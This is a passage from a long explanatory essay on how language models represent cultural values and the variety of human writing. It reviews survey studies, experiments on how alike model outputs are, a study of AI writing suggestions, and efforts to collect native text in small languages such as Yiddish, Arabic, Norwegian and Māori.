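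The models did not reliably express the values of a language's speakers when using that language. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to Americans than to the Dutch. In Danish, three were closer to Americans than to Danes, including the oldest model and the smallest. In Portuguese, none leaned towards American values. Gemma models that were better at a language also matched its speakers better. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English, and those that were better at Dutch matched Dutch speakers less well.

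The highest correlation between a model and a population was about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at 0.7 to 0.95. Answers from people in another country would usually have predicted Danish values better than a model's answers in Danish. The low correlations are partly due to noise, because the models often gave contradictory answers when the researchers asked about the same topics in different words.

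### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Newer models have not solved the problem. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a different survey, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate behavior was in 150 scenarios. The scenarios combined 15 behaviors, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with ten situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average ratings in each society, which tested how well the models could describe other societies' norms rather than which answers they give by default.

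| Model | Estimated spread between societies, relative to the real spread | Average correlation with the real differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models made societies look less than half as different as they are. Within a single society, the four models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so a general tendency to avoid extreme ratings does not explain the small differences between societies. The models also poorly predicted which societies were stricter about a given scenario, since even a correlation of 0.33 explains only about 11% of the variation. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had found something similar in other models, whose descriptions of different countries clustered near the middle of the scale.

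Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in local languages for 16 societies. This raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and restored between 22% and 69% of the missing spread, depending on the model. But when the team asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages, the extra spread matched the survey better than the results from English prompts in only two of the four models. Prompting in a local language also can't distinguish societies that share that language. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced the difference in either Arabic or English.

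When the prompt named no society, the ratings of three models were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth model the United States came second. These default ratings were less close to those of real Americans, who ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies.

The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 15 behaviors. If it is right, even a larger native corpus may lack some norms, because they are so ordinary that nobody writes them down in any language.

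On average, 70% of the survey's respondents in each society were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

### Naming a country, or choosing another country's model

A user can also tell a model which culture to represent. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a questionnaire based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who compared national cultures. Without instructions, most models were closest to the United States. When the system prompt named a country, seven of the eight moved closer to it. A simple instruction can therefore bring out some values that models don't express by default.

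The results were poor for Japan and China, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. So a model developed in a country does not necessarily reflect that country's outlook. One reason may be that Chinese and American developers train on much of the same web text, but the experiment did not test that.

Asking a model to write from a named group's perspective can also misrepresent that group. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies in which models imitated particular groups of people. The models often reproduced a group's average opinion but not the range of opinions within it, and sometimes they repeated what outsiders believe about the group. The user also has to know in advance which perspective to ask for.

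### What survey questions miss

Survey tests often force a choice. *Self-Alignment* (2024), for example, used 237 questions with two possible answers each, so a model that would normally reply "it depends on your family" had to choose one. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that direct questions may also trigger safety training and hide what the model would say in an ordinary conversation. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) avoids this by giving models personal dilemmas that end with "What should I do?" and scoring the advice.

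A model's survey answers can also depend on how the questions are worded. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tests three assumptions behind these surveys: that a model's cultural leaning does not depend on how the test is designed, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. It reports significant problems with the survey method. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models were fairly consistent within one language but could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and in English. Broad findings may be more reliable than exact rankings. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, all four models still underestimated the differences between societies after the team changed the question and then the scale.

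A national average is a crude measure of a culture. A country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same average as one where half answer 5 and half answer 6. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) therefore compares models with the full distribution of answers. It also treats Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as separate cases, although all three interviews were in Arabic. A model that matched a country's average could still leave out dissenters like Sarah Chapone, whose views may be the most useful to keep.

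The result also depends on which questions go into an index. On the individualism scale that *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* builds from the World Values Survey, Japan scores higher than the United States (4.07 against 3.52 out of 5), but Hofstede's index puts the United States far ahead. The same answers from a model could therefore look Japanese on one index and American on the other.

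### Different models, similar answers

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests in English from real conversations and generated 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts, much as Dolezal and colleagues did for web pages.

When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and request. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers were about as similar to those of an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81), as to those of another Chinese model, from Alibaba's Qwen family (0.82). Asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that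 the developers may share sources of data or have trained on other models' output, but they could not check because companies keep the details private.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request would normally be. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer this as a guide to the scale, not as a fair comparison. To find a better comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, picked out pairs of answers from the same data that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the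 similarity comes from answering the same question in the same kind of prose.

For some requests, the repetition is obvious without similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model read 2,150 metaphors about time from 43 of the original models, and it found a river in 90.2% of them. It found one in 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity, so most human answers might also have mentioned a river.

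Changing the prompt helped a little. In two of their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would say and then do something else. With these prompts, the most common idea on a topic fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The text clearly became more varied, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

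### A comparison with people in 13 languages

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison with human answers in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. About three volunteers had already answered each prompt, and the researchers generated 50 answers to it from each of 23 open models.

| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
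|---|---|
| The same model, twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching to another model therefore gives more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking another person. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 were more alike than two people were. The other eight each included one of two very small models that often wrote gibberish in languages other than English.

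The models' answers were on average four times as long as the volunteers', which could affect the scores. The gap between one model and several people hardly changed when the team cut every text to 500 characters, but it did not repeat this check for pairs of different models.

In 12 of the 13 languages, two models' answers were more alike than two people's. The exception was Basque, the only low-resource language in the set. This may be because several models wrote Basque badly, and nonsensical answers resemble each other less than competent ones do. Models with a better command of a language tended to give less varied answers in it, even after Davey and colleagues excluded cases where a model often answered in the wrong language. As models improve in small languages, their writing in those languages may therefore become more uniform. However, one small language is thin evidence for this,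 and the study did not establish that competence causes the loss of variety.

These experiments compare answers within one language, so they don't show whether a model's Japanese answers express the same views as its English ones. The scores also don't measure the error correlation *r* in the formula for the effective number of sources, since two essays about arranged marriage could score 0.75 and reach opposite conclusions.

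### Indian and American writers with AI suggestions

If models sound alike, people who write with them may start to sound alike too. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans from Prolific, a website for paid online tasks. All had lived in their own country since birth. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, and the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write without them.

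Each person wrote four short texts in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. In the groups with AI, a suggestion of up to ten words appeared whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second. The writer could accept it with the tab key or keep typing. The model had no instructions to write like an American, but the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

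To compare the resulting 472 texts, the researchers measured how similar in meaning every Indian text was to every American text on the same topic. They also trained a simple classifier to tell which country a writer came from.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier accuracy, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
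| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 (54%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 (13%) | 5 of 36 (14%) |

AI made Indian and American texts more alike by a little under half a standard deviation, and texts within each country more alike by a smaller amount. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who wrote with AI to people from the other country who wrote without it. AI moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing about twice as far as it moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing, though both shifts were small. Corrected grammar does not explain the result, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

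The emails are the most striking case because they mention no foods or festivals. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 55% of the time, so the classifier could barely tell the two countries apart when people wrote with AI. But it had only 65 emails.

Some of the lost detail was cultural. One participant who wrote without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and cows at Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. Another, who used AI, wrote of family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. The second text also mentioned oil lamps, fireworks and painting the house, so it was blander but still recognizably Indian. AI had only a weak effect on what people chose to write about. Sushi, which no Indian participant chose without AI, appeared in three texts written with it, and the differences in the last two rows of the table could easily be due to chance.

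The similarity result is probably real but less certain than its tiny *p*-value implies. The test treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the texts and each text appeared in 24 to 36 pairs, which is another case of Galton's problem.

Some convergence was also almost inevitable, because suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' texts and 42% in the Americans'. Even so, the classifier identified the writer's country 83.5% of the time. Writers rejected most suggestions, and the model switched to Indian ones once the text gave it an Indian context. Agarwal and colleagues propose that writing tools ask users for samples of their own work and adapt to them, which might preserve more of the difference between the two groups.

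The experiment tested style and descriptive detail, not moral judgment. Nor did it test whether people keep writing this way after the suggestions stop.

### Evidence from other kinds of writing

The review by Sourati and colleagues covers a wider range of settings. It cites a study of college application essays in which AI-written essays resembled those of well-off applicants and varied less than human-written ones. Other studies found that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific journals. These come closer to showing a change in public writing, but such trends are harder to attribute to AI than the results of a randomized experiment. The review also describes research showing that people soften their accents when they speak to voice assistants, and notes that people tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to. If people do this with AI, it could influence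 even those who only read its messages.

AI assistance can also make communication more efficient and more positive in tone, as Sourati and colleagues acknowledge. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, it cut the time per text by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. Research on creative writing suggests that AI can improve each person's work while making the works more alike, so individual writers have little reason to stop using it.

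The paper on Hakka, *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, summarizes a larger study that Sourati and colleagues published in 2026. Across more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets, rewriting with a language model kept the main content but reduced variation in the writing's complexity and weakened clues to the writer's identity. A Hakka speaker's text might keep all its facts but lose the local words, kinship terms or forms of politeness that made it recognizably Hakka.

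But the paper warns against treating such results as proof that a minority language is declining. The results show a plausible mechanism in other populations and tasks, such as Indian participants writing in English. To show a decline in Hakka, researchers would have to follow what its speakers write over time and separate the effect of AI from older pressures, such as schools and workplaces that use Mandarin. The paper also warns that if AI is bad at Hakka, speakers may switch to a larger language to get useful help, and their writing then never enters a Hakka corpus.

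### When human-written text is partly AI

Labels such as "human-written" can hide this influence. A collector might reasonably attribute the AI-assisted texts in the Indian experiment to the participants, who chose the topics, typed about half of the characters and accepted each suggestion that was added, even though the same model helped write all of the texts.

Suppose a project pays 1,000 people to describe how their families settle arguments, and many use the same AI assistant. If this creates an average correlation of 0.05 between their errors, the effective number of sources is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. The 0.05 is invented, and people from one society would have correlated errors even without AI. But the example shows that a weak common influence can greatly reduce the effective number of sources in a large collection, which a count of contributors would not reveal.

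Researchers who collect human writing already have trouble knowing whether a person wrote it. Schaeffer and colleagues asked online workers to answer three prompts so they could compare human answers with their models' answers. They did not use the submissions because they suspected that models had written most of them, and they recommend checking where answers come from. Agarwal and colleagues disabled copying and pasting on their website and logged every suggestion that a writer accepted. This gives a fairly good record of how each text was written, although someone could still retype an answer from another screen.

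Text written before late 2022 is largely free of the problem, but it doesn't show what people think now. For newer text, a collector would need to know how each contributor wrote it, as well as who they are and what language they speak.

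## Projects that collect human-written text in many languages

Yiddish has about a million speakers and a large printed literature, but little of it is on the open web. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that Yiddish accounted for 0.0019% of pages in Common Crawl's September 2025 archive. That is about 45,000 pages out of 2.39 billion.

In *MAMELOSHNLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined what such web pages contain, built their own Yiddish corpus and trained a model on it.

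### What the "Yiddish" pages contained

Katz and colleagues started with mC4, a widely used corpus that other researchers had extracted from Common Crawl in 101 languages. Its Yiddish section has 143,708 pages. Yiddish is a Germanic language usually written in Hebrew letters, so software easily confuses it with Hebrew. The team trained a small classifier on the Yiddish and Hebrew Wikipedias to tell the two apart. For about 50,000 pages, the web address also indicated the language, and the classifier's label matched it 99.6% of the time.

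To find machine translation, the team looked for web addresses that mark a page as one of many language versions of a site. Genuine publishers sometimes use such addresses too, so the team also counted the versions. In samples of 50 sites each, the suspected sites averaged 25 labeled language versions, while the native Yiddish sites averaged fewer than one. Most of the suspected sites offered gambling, games, pornography or spam. Native Yiddish speakers live mainly in Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, which are very unlikely to publish such things openly.

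| Pages labeled as Yiddish in mC4 | Number | Share | Hebrew-origin words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% | 10.2% |
| Suspected machine translation | 42,765 | 29.8% | 3.6% |
| Actually Hebrew | 31,485 | 21.9% | – |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% | 9.4% |

The last row includes short fragments and small, uncatalogued Yiddish sites, so the true shares of native and machine-translated pages are probably both a little higher.

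The last column is an independent check. Yiddish has many everyday words from Hebrew or Aramaic, including its usual words for "perhaps" and "almost". Katz and colleagues counted these words using a dictionary of about 5,400 words and 2,900 phrases, leaving out very short words and common function words. The suspected machine translations had about a third as many as the native pages. The translations were understandable but lacked much of what distinguishes Yiddish from German.

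### A corpus made mostly of books

Katz and colleagues then collected 915 million words from nine sources they trusted. About 723 million, or 79%, came from more than 12,000 books digitized by the Yiddish Book Center, an American non-profit. Most of the books date from the last hundred years. Two discussion forums supplied 177 million words. News sites, a community newspaper, Wikipedia and a Yiddish translation of the Hebrew Bible made up the remaining 2%.

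The result is about three times as large as the whole Yiddish section of mC4, including spam. Yiddish therefore had plenty of text, but most of it was on paper. Rarely printed languages don't have a similar body of text to collect.

The forums were the only substantial public source of informal present-day Yiddish the team could find. To protect the writers, the team deleted usernames, dates and reply links, cut the posts into pieces and shuffled them. This makes it hard to reconstruct anyone's history, but it also removes the record of who was arguing with whom. A model trained on the pieces can still learn both sides of an argument, but it may not learn that one was a reply to the other.

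### Hebrew-origin words in the finished model

The team continued training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on this corpus and some English text. They then tested it on 5,287 sentences by Yiddish writers, which scholars and professional translators had put into English. The models had to translate the English back into Yiddish. The new corpus contained none of the source documents.

In the writers' own sentences, 6.2% of the content words were of Hebrew origin. The original Llama used such words 1.6% of the time and the new model 4.7%, which closes about two thirds of the gap. When a writer's sentence contained at least one of these words, the new model produced a matching one 52.4% of the time, compared with 16.0% for Llama. Llama often chose a Germanic word instead, or rephrased the sentence to avoid the problem. (The 10.2% for native web pages is not the right target here, because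 those pages are a different kind of writing.)

Scores on a standard measure of translation quality correlated only weakly (0.23) with the share of Hebrew-origin words that a translation recovered. A developer who relied on that measure could lose much of the language's Hebrew-origin vocabulary without noticing.

The new model also did better on Yiddish grammar and had the highest average over 14 tests, 62.6 against 56.8 for Llama. It scored lower than Qwen3, a Chinese model of the same size, on all three tests that software had translated into Yiddish, though only narrowly on one. This resembles the Norwegian experiment, in which native text helped on tests written by Norwegians but not on those adapted from English.

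How much the choice of sources contributed is less clear. Katz and colleagues compared their model with Llama as Meta released it, not with a Llama trained on the same amount of Yiddish from mC4, so some of the gain may come from having more Yiddish of any kind. Text quality probably mattered too, since machine-translated pages have a low rate of Hebrew-origin words, but measuring its effect would require the comparison with mC4.

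These tests cover grammar, names, translation, paraphrase and some common sense, but not moral or political outlook. Writers who use the same Hebrew-origin word for "family" can disagree about who should be in charge of one. The corpus must contain many such disagreements, since it combines a century of novels and essays with forums whose users are probably mostly Orthodox. But the model may have learned to express Llama's existing opinions in better Yiddish. Giving both models a values survey in Yiddish would be an easy way to start checking.

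### Sending the crawler to more websites

The Yiddish project needed researchers who knew the language and a library that had already scanned its books. Common Crawl's Web Languages Project requires much less. As Ortiz Suarez (2024) explains in *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, it invites speakers of languages other than English to submit the addresses of sites they know. The crawler then uses these addresses as starting points.

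In the project's first year, 67 people made 266 contributions, adding more than 4,700 web addresses. By the end of that year, 42 of the language lists, including the one for Yiddish, still needed a native speaker to check them. Common Crawl's usual language detector could not recognize seven of those 42 languages, so a developer searching by language label would never find pages in Cornish or Sardinian, even if the crawler had collected them.

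In 2026, the Qatar Computing Research Institute made a much larger contribution, donating 30,000 Arabic sites to Common Crawl. Ten native speakers from across the region had spent about four months judging 3,000 sites each, reading a sample of 20 articles per site. OpenAI's GPT-4o had also rated the pages. Burchell, a research engineer at Common Crawl, describes removing the sites that the annotators considered bad, those that GPT-4o rejected, and those that were unreachable or no longer in Arabic. This left 18,200 sites.

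GPT-4o's judgments strongly affected the outcome. It rejected 28.9% of the sites that native speakers had rated as medium quality, and Burchell removed these as a precaution. It rejected a smaller share, 23.4%, of the sites they had rated as low quality, which suggests that its judgments of borderline sites were not very reliable. The project was meant to make the crawl more diverse, but it gave an American model's judgments precedence over those of Arabic speakers for thousands of pages' worth of writing.

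The institute had taken its donated list from 80 older Common Crawl archives, so the sites were not new discoveries. The donation may still help, because fewer than half of the sites that passed the quality check appeared in the three recent crawls that Burchell searched. Starting from the donated sites should lead the crawler to more of their pages and to the sites they link to. It is harder to say which societies will benefit, because Burchell could infer a country for only a quarter of the sites, and the language label "Arabic" would not distinguish Moroccan writers from Iraqi ones.

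### Recognizing what the crawler brings back

New pages are of little use if language-identification software assigns them to the wrong language. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) asked more than 80 volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, to label the language of real web text. The resulting test set has 373,230 lines in 109 languages, though four languages have only one line each. Volunteers who annotated 100 documents could become co-authors of the paper.

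The team used the test to check eight language detectors. They scored each with the F1 measure, which falls when a detector misses text in a language or assigns the wrong text to it. GlotLID, which covers well over a thousand languages, scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covers. No detector scored above 79.3 on the web text. The clean and web tests include different sets of languages, so the drop is approximate, but tests on clean text make the detectors look better than they are.

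For most of the smallest languages, GlotLID's only training text was the Bible, so it may recognize a sermon in one of those languages but miss a football report. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that it is biased toward religious text when it sorts web pages. This bias may partly explain why Penedo and colleagues found mostly Bible pages in the smallest languages.

CommonLID has the same weakness to some degree, because the team used existing detectors to choose pages for the volunteers. Otherwise, volunteers would have had to read random web pages until they found their own language, which could take a very long time for a small language. At the online events, some volunteers had hardly anything to annotate. The benchmark can improve the sorting of text that software already partly recognizes, but it doesn't add any new writing.

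### A million books from Harvard

Libraries hold much writing that web crawlers haven't reached. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) released the text of 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard Library, which Google had scanned in a project that began in 2006. The volumes contain 242 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as much text as most small languages are likely to have. People wrote nearly all of it long before software could help them write.

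The collection covers about 250 languages, but English is the main language of half the volumes, and English, German, French, Italian and Spanish together account for 87%. When Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) prepared a new edition, *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, they looked for 30 volumes in each language and found enough in only 82 languages.

Of the volumes with a usable date, 89% appeared between 1820 and 1920, when the European empires were at their height and few of their subjects could have written a book. The 1901 census of India recorded about 5% of people, and fewer than 1% of women, as able to read and write. A book in the collection about marriage in an Indian village is therefore more likely to be by an official or a missionary than by a villager. Murdock and White's sample of societies had the same weakness. A model trained on such books may learn a lot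 about a people but also pick up the opinions of those who ruled them.

Cargnelutti and colleagues warn users about racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the texts. Deleting the offensive books would be a poor remedy. The pamphlets that attacked slavery or the marriage laws describe the same cruelties as the books that defended them, so a program that searches for offensive language might remove both.

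Software that turns scanned pages into text misreads letters, runs columns together and leaves page numbers in the middle of sentences. The collection averaged about 88 out of 100 on two measures of text quality, with wide variation between volumes. In the first edition, the team did additional cleaning only for the five largest languages, so the text in the smallest languages remained the roughest. The new edition applies its cleaning steps to all 250 languages.

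Scanning errors are difficult to remove without also removing old language. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a small modern model to measure how unpredictable each paragraph was, in bits per byte. The least predictable paragraphs were mostly garbled scans, but older books also had higher scores. The typical score fell steadily from about 2.5 in the seventeenth century to 1.4 in the middle of the nineteenth and 1.0 in the middle of the twentieth. A single cutoff for the whole collection would therefore remove good old pages along with garbled modern ones.

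For this reason, Lowry-Duda and colleagues mostly label the text instead of deleting it. Each paragraph has its score and, where software could identify it, its language. The new edition also marks about 124 million paragraphs that duplicate others, and links each to one representative copy. This lets developers count a much-reprinted passage as one source, while keeping every copy for historians who study how widely it circulated.

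### Open collections and paid agreements

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled *Common Corpus*, about 2 trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or under an open license, including government documents, scientific papers, computer code and old books and newspapers. None of it is machine-translated. They compared the corpus with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, an English web corpus, and found that fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped, so it mostly adds text that web corpora lack.

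*Common Corpus* has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Langlais and colleagues took its books and newspapers only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, partly because they could check the copyright rules there. The small amounts of Bengali, Persian and Urdu in the collection are limited to what Western libraries had chosen to buy, accept or take, and libraries in Dhaka, Tehran and Lahore would presumably have chosen differently.

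Copyright also explains why the text in such collections is so old. A developer who wants to use work by living authors has to get permission, and Norway has tried to arrange this nationally. According to the National Library of Norway, the government reached an agreement through the library in December 2025 with Kopinor, which licenses copyrighted work. The agreement allows Norwegian and Sami language models to be trained on newspaper text more than a year old. On its *national library* page, Kopinor calls it the first agreement of its kind in the world and says that rights-holders receive payment. The contract, Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), also names organizations of authors, translators, journalists, photographers and composers.

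The two sides had evidence about the text's value for training models. According to NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts*, researchers had trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted material, and rights-holders followed the work through regular meetings. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* reports that adding books and newspapers together tended to improve the models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse.

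The result for fiction is somewhat doubtful because it depends on what the tests measure. Novels are a poor source of quiz answers, but they show how people in a society quarrel, court and forgive each other. If payments to authors followed test scores, novelists would earn the least, even though their work might be the best guide to a culture's outlook.

### Text from before the chatbots

The simplest way to keep out AI-written text is to filter documents by date. ChatGPT cannot have written a page that Common Crawl saved in 2019, so developers don't need a detector to rule it out. Common Crawl still offers its older archives, and the Internet Archive, which has been saving web pages since 1996, reached one trillion in October 2025. *Common Corpus* lists the year each document appeared, so developers can choose any cutoff.

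Some developers have chosen very early cutoff dates for their training text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues mention TypewriterLM, trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, nearly all of it from the Harvard books, and talkie-1930, trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Text this old contains no chatbot prose. The models could also serve as a baseline for measuring how far later models have moved from earlier ways of writing.

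An early date does not guarantee native text, though. mC4 comes from crawls made before 2021, yet at least 29.8% of its Yiddish pages were machine-translated. A cutoff in late 2022 would keep all of them. Dates can also be missing or wrong. About a third of the records for the full Harvard collection had no usable date.

The greater drawback of relying on old text is that it leaves out later changes in a culture. An English legal corpus that ended in 1860 would include Blackstone's defence of the marriage laws but not Parliament's later decision to abandon them. A corpus that ended in 1930 would contain little by the people who later led most African countries to independence. A 2022 cutoff leaves out much less for now, but it will leave out more as the years pass.

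The Norwegian agreement avoids this because its one-year limit moves forward with each new model, but future models will then train on newspaper articles that journalists may have written with chatbots. A developer could keep the older archive as a reference and also use newer text, checking it more carefully.

### Languages that people mostly speak

These methods don't help much with languages that people seldom write, so collectors have to record speech and transcribe it. *Oral to Web* (2026) describes 107 hours of transcribed recordings in 40 languages of Bangladesh, many of which had practically no digital presence. At about 130 words a minute, that would be roughly 830,000 words, or an average of 21,000 per language. This is enough to begin work on speech recognition but far too little to represent what the speakers disagree about.

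Larger efforts are under way in Africa. By 2025, African Next Voices, a project with Gates Foundation funding, had recorded about 9,000 hours of people talking about farming, health, education and other daily matters in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. A full transcript would come to about 70 million words, roughly a tenth of the number in the Yiddish books alone.

Speech may contain things that books and websites leave out. Eriksson and colleagues suspected that some everyday norms are too ordinary for anyone to write down, but people may well mention them when a cousin or neighbour asks for advice. What collectors record depends largely on what they ask for. If they ask a speaker to describe a photograph of a market, they will get good vocabulary for vegetables and prices, but if they ask her why her brothers no longer speak to each other, her answer may reveal what she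 thinks siblings owe one another. Transcribers then have to decide how to spell the words, since the language may have no settled spelling, and whether to keep hesitations, jokes and words from other languages.

Existing recordings can also supply text. *Sunflower* (2025) describes a corpus for Ugandan languages drawn from digitized books, web articles and transcribed audio, including radio. After cleaning, it had about 750 million characters, probably less than a fifth of the Yiddish corpus, though it covers many more languages. Some of these had so little text that the developers added machine translations of English sentences, even though the project was meant to serve African languages. Paying people to write or talk would have produced text less dependent on English, but more slowly and at a much higher cost.

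### Who may say no

Ortiz Suarez writes that languages and the content in them ultimately belong to the communities that speak them. Common Crawl's controls, however, are for website owners, who can tell its crawler not to visit their sites. The foundation also publishes a registry of legal requests to opt out. A speaker who objects to a recording of her grandmother on someone else's site has no comparable control.

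Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has tried to keep its language data under the community's control. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori phrases aloud, collected more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days, and used them to build its own speech recognition software. When Lionbridge, an American company that supplied data to developers, offered to pay for recordings, Te Hiku declined. The language had nearly disappeared after schools punished children for speaking it, and Te Hiku did not want outsiders to sell it back to Māori as a product. Others may use its data only under a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires that Māori benefit.

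| Collection | Amount | Who chooses the material | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yiddish corpus | 915 million words | Researchers | License from the Yiddish Book Center; fair use for the forums |
| Web Languages Project | 4,700 addresses by 2025, then 18,200 Arabic sites | Volunteers, annotators and Common Crawl | Site owners can opt out |
| Harvard books | 983,004 volumes | Librarians, over centuries | None needed, since copyright has expired |
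| Norwegian newspapers | Issues more than a year old | Editors and the National Library | Paid agreement with rights-holders |
| Te Hiku recordings | More than 300 hours | A Māori organization | Te Hiku's own license |

Te Hiku controls only its own recordings. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on almost 1,400 hours of audio labeled as Māori. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but OpenAI could collect anything in Māori on the public web without asking.

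When a community refuses to contribute, speakers of its language may get worse software, and everyone else loses a source that may have been more independent than most. Communities from which outsiders have taken land and children have the strongest reasons to refuse, and their views may be among those that differ most from what is already in the corpus.

But although that makes their text valuable to others, it doesn't give others a right to it. Some songs and stories are meant for particular families or seasons, and publishing them to improve a chatbot would damage the culture that the collectors hoped to preserve. It seems right to respect a community's refusal when it made the recordings itself or has always restricted who may hear them.

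The claim is weaker for writing that its author published for strangers to read. Communities also disagree internally, and their representatives may prefer to leave dissenters out. The men who governed England in 1735, for example, would probably have withheld Sarah Chapone's pamphlet on marriage if they had been able to. A rule that requires the consent of a community's leaders should therefore also let members contribute on their own.

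Many refusals to share text are objections to the terms offered. Norwegian publishers agreed once the terms included payment and a one-year delay. The Yiddish Book Center allowed Katz and colleagues to train on its library, and they released the model for non-commercial use only. Te Hiku has shared its data with partners who accept its conditions. A developer who wants text from a community that has good reason to distrust outsiders will probably have to offer similar terms, and the community may still refuse.

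## Whether curated text still shapes the finished model

A community can agree to share its writing and still have almost no influence on a model. Suppose a project collects 100 million tokens of essays, letters and transcribed conversations in one small language. In a training run of 22 trillion tokens, the length of the K2-Horizon runs, the collection would make up one token in every 220,000 unless the developers gave it extra weight. It would also have to pass the quality filters, and post-training might later override what the model learned from it.

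### Giving small languages more weight

Developers of multilingual models rarely sample languages in proportion to the text available. A common alternative is temperature sampling. If language *i* has a share *q*ᵢ of the corpus, the probability that the next training document comes from it is

*p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ^α / (*q*₁^α + *q*₂^α + … + *q*ₙ^α),

where α is usually between 0 and 1. At α = 1 every language keeps its original share, and at α = 0 all languages get the same share. Chatbots that generate text at a low temperature use the same operation with a power above 1, which makes rare views rarer. A power below 1 makes rare languages more common. With three languages and α = 0.3, the numbers are as follows.

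| Share of the corpus | Share to the power 0.3 | Sampling probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.969 | 56.8% | × 0.63 |
| 0.09 | 0.486 | 28.5% | × 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.251 | 14.7% | × 14.7 |

If the training run has as many tokens as the corpus, training goes through the smallest language's text almost 15 times but covers only about 63% of the largest language's text.

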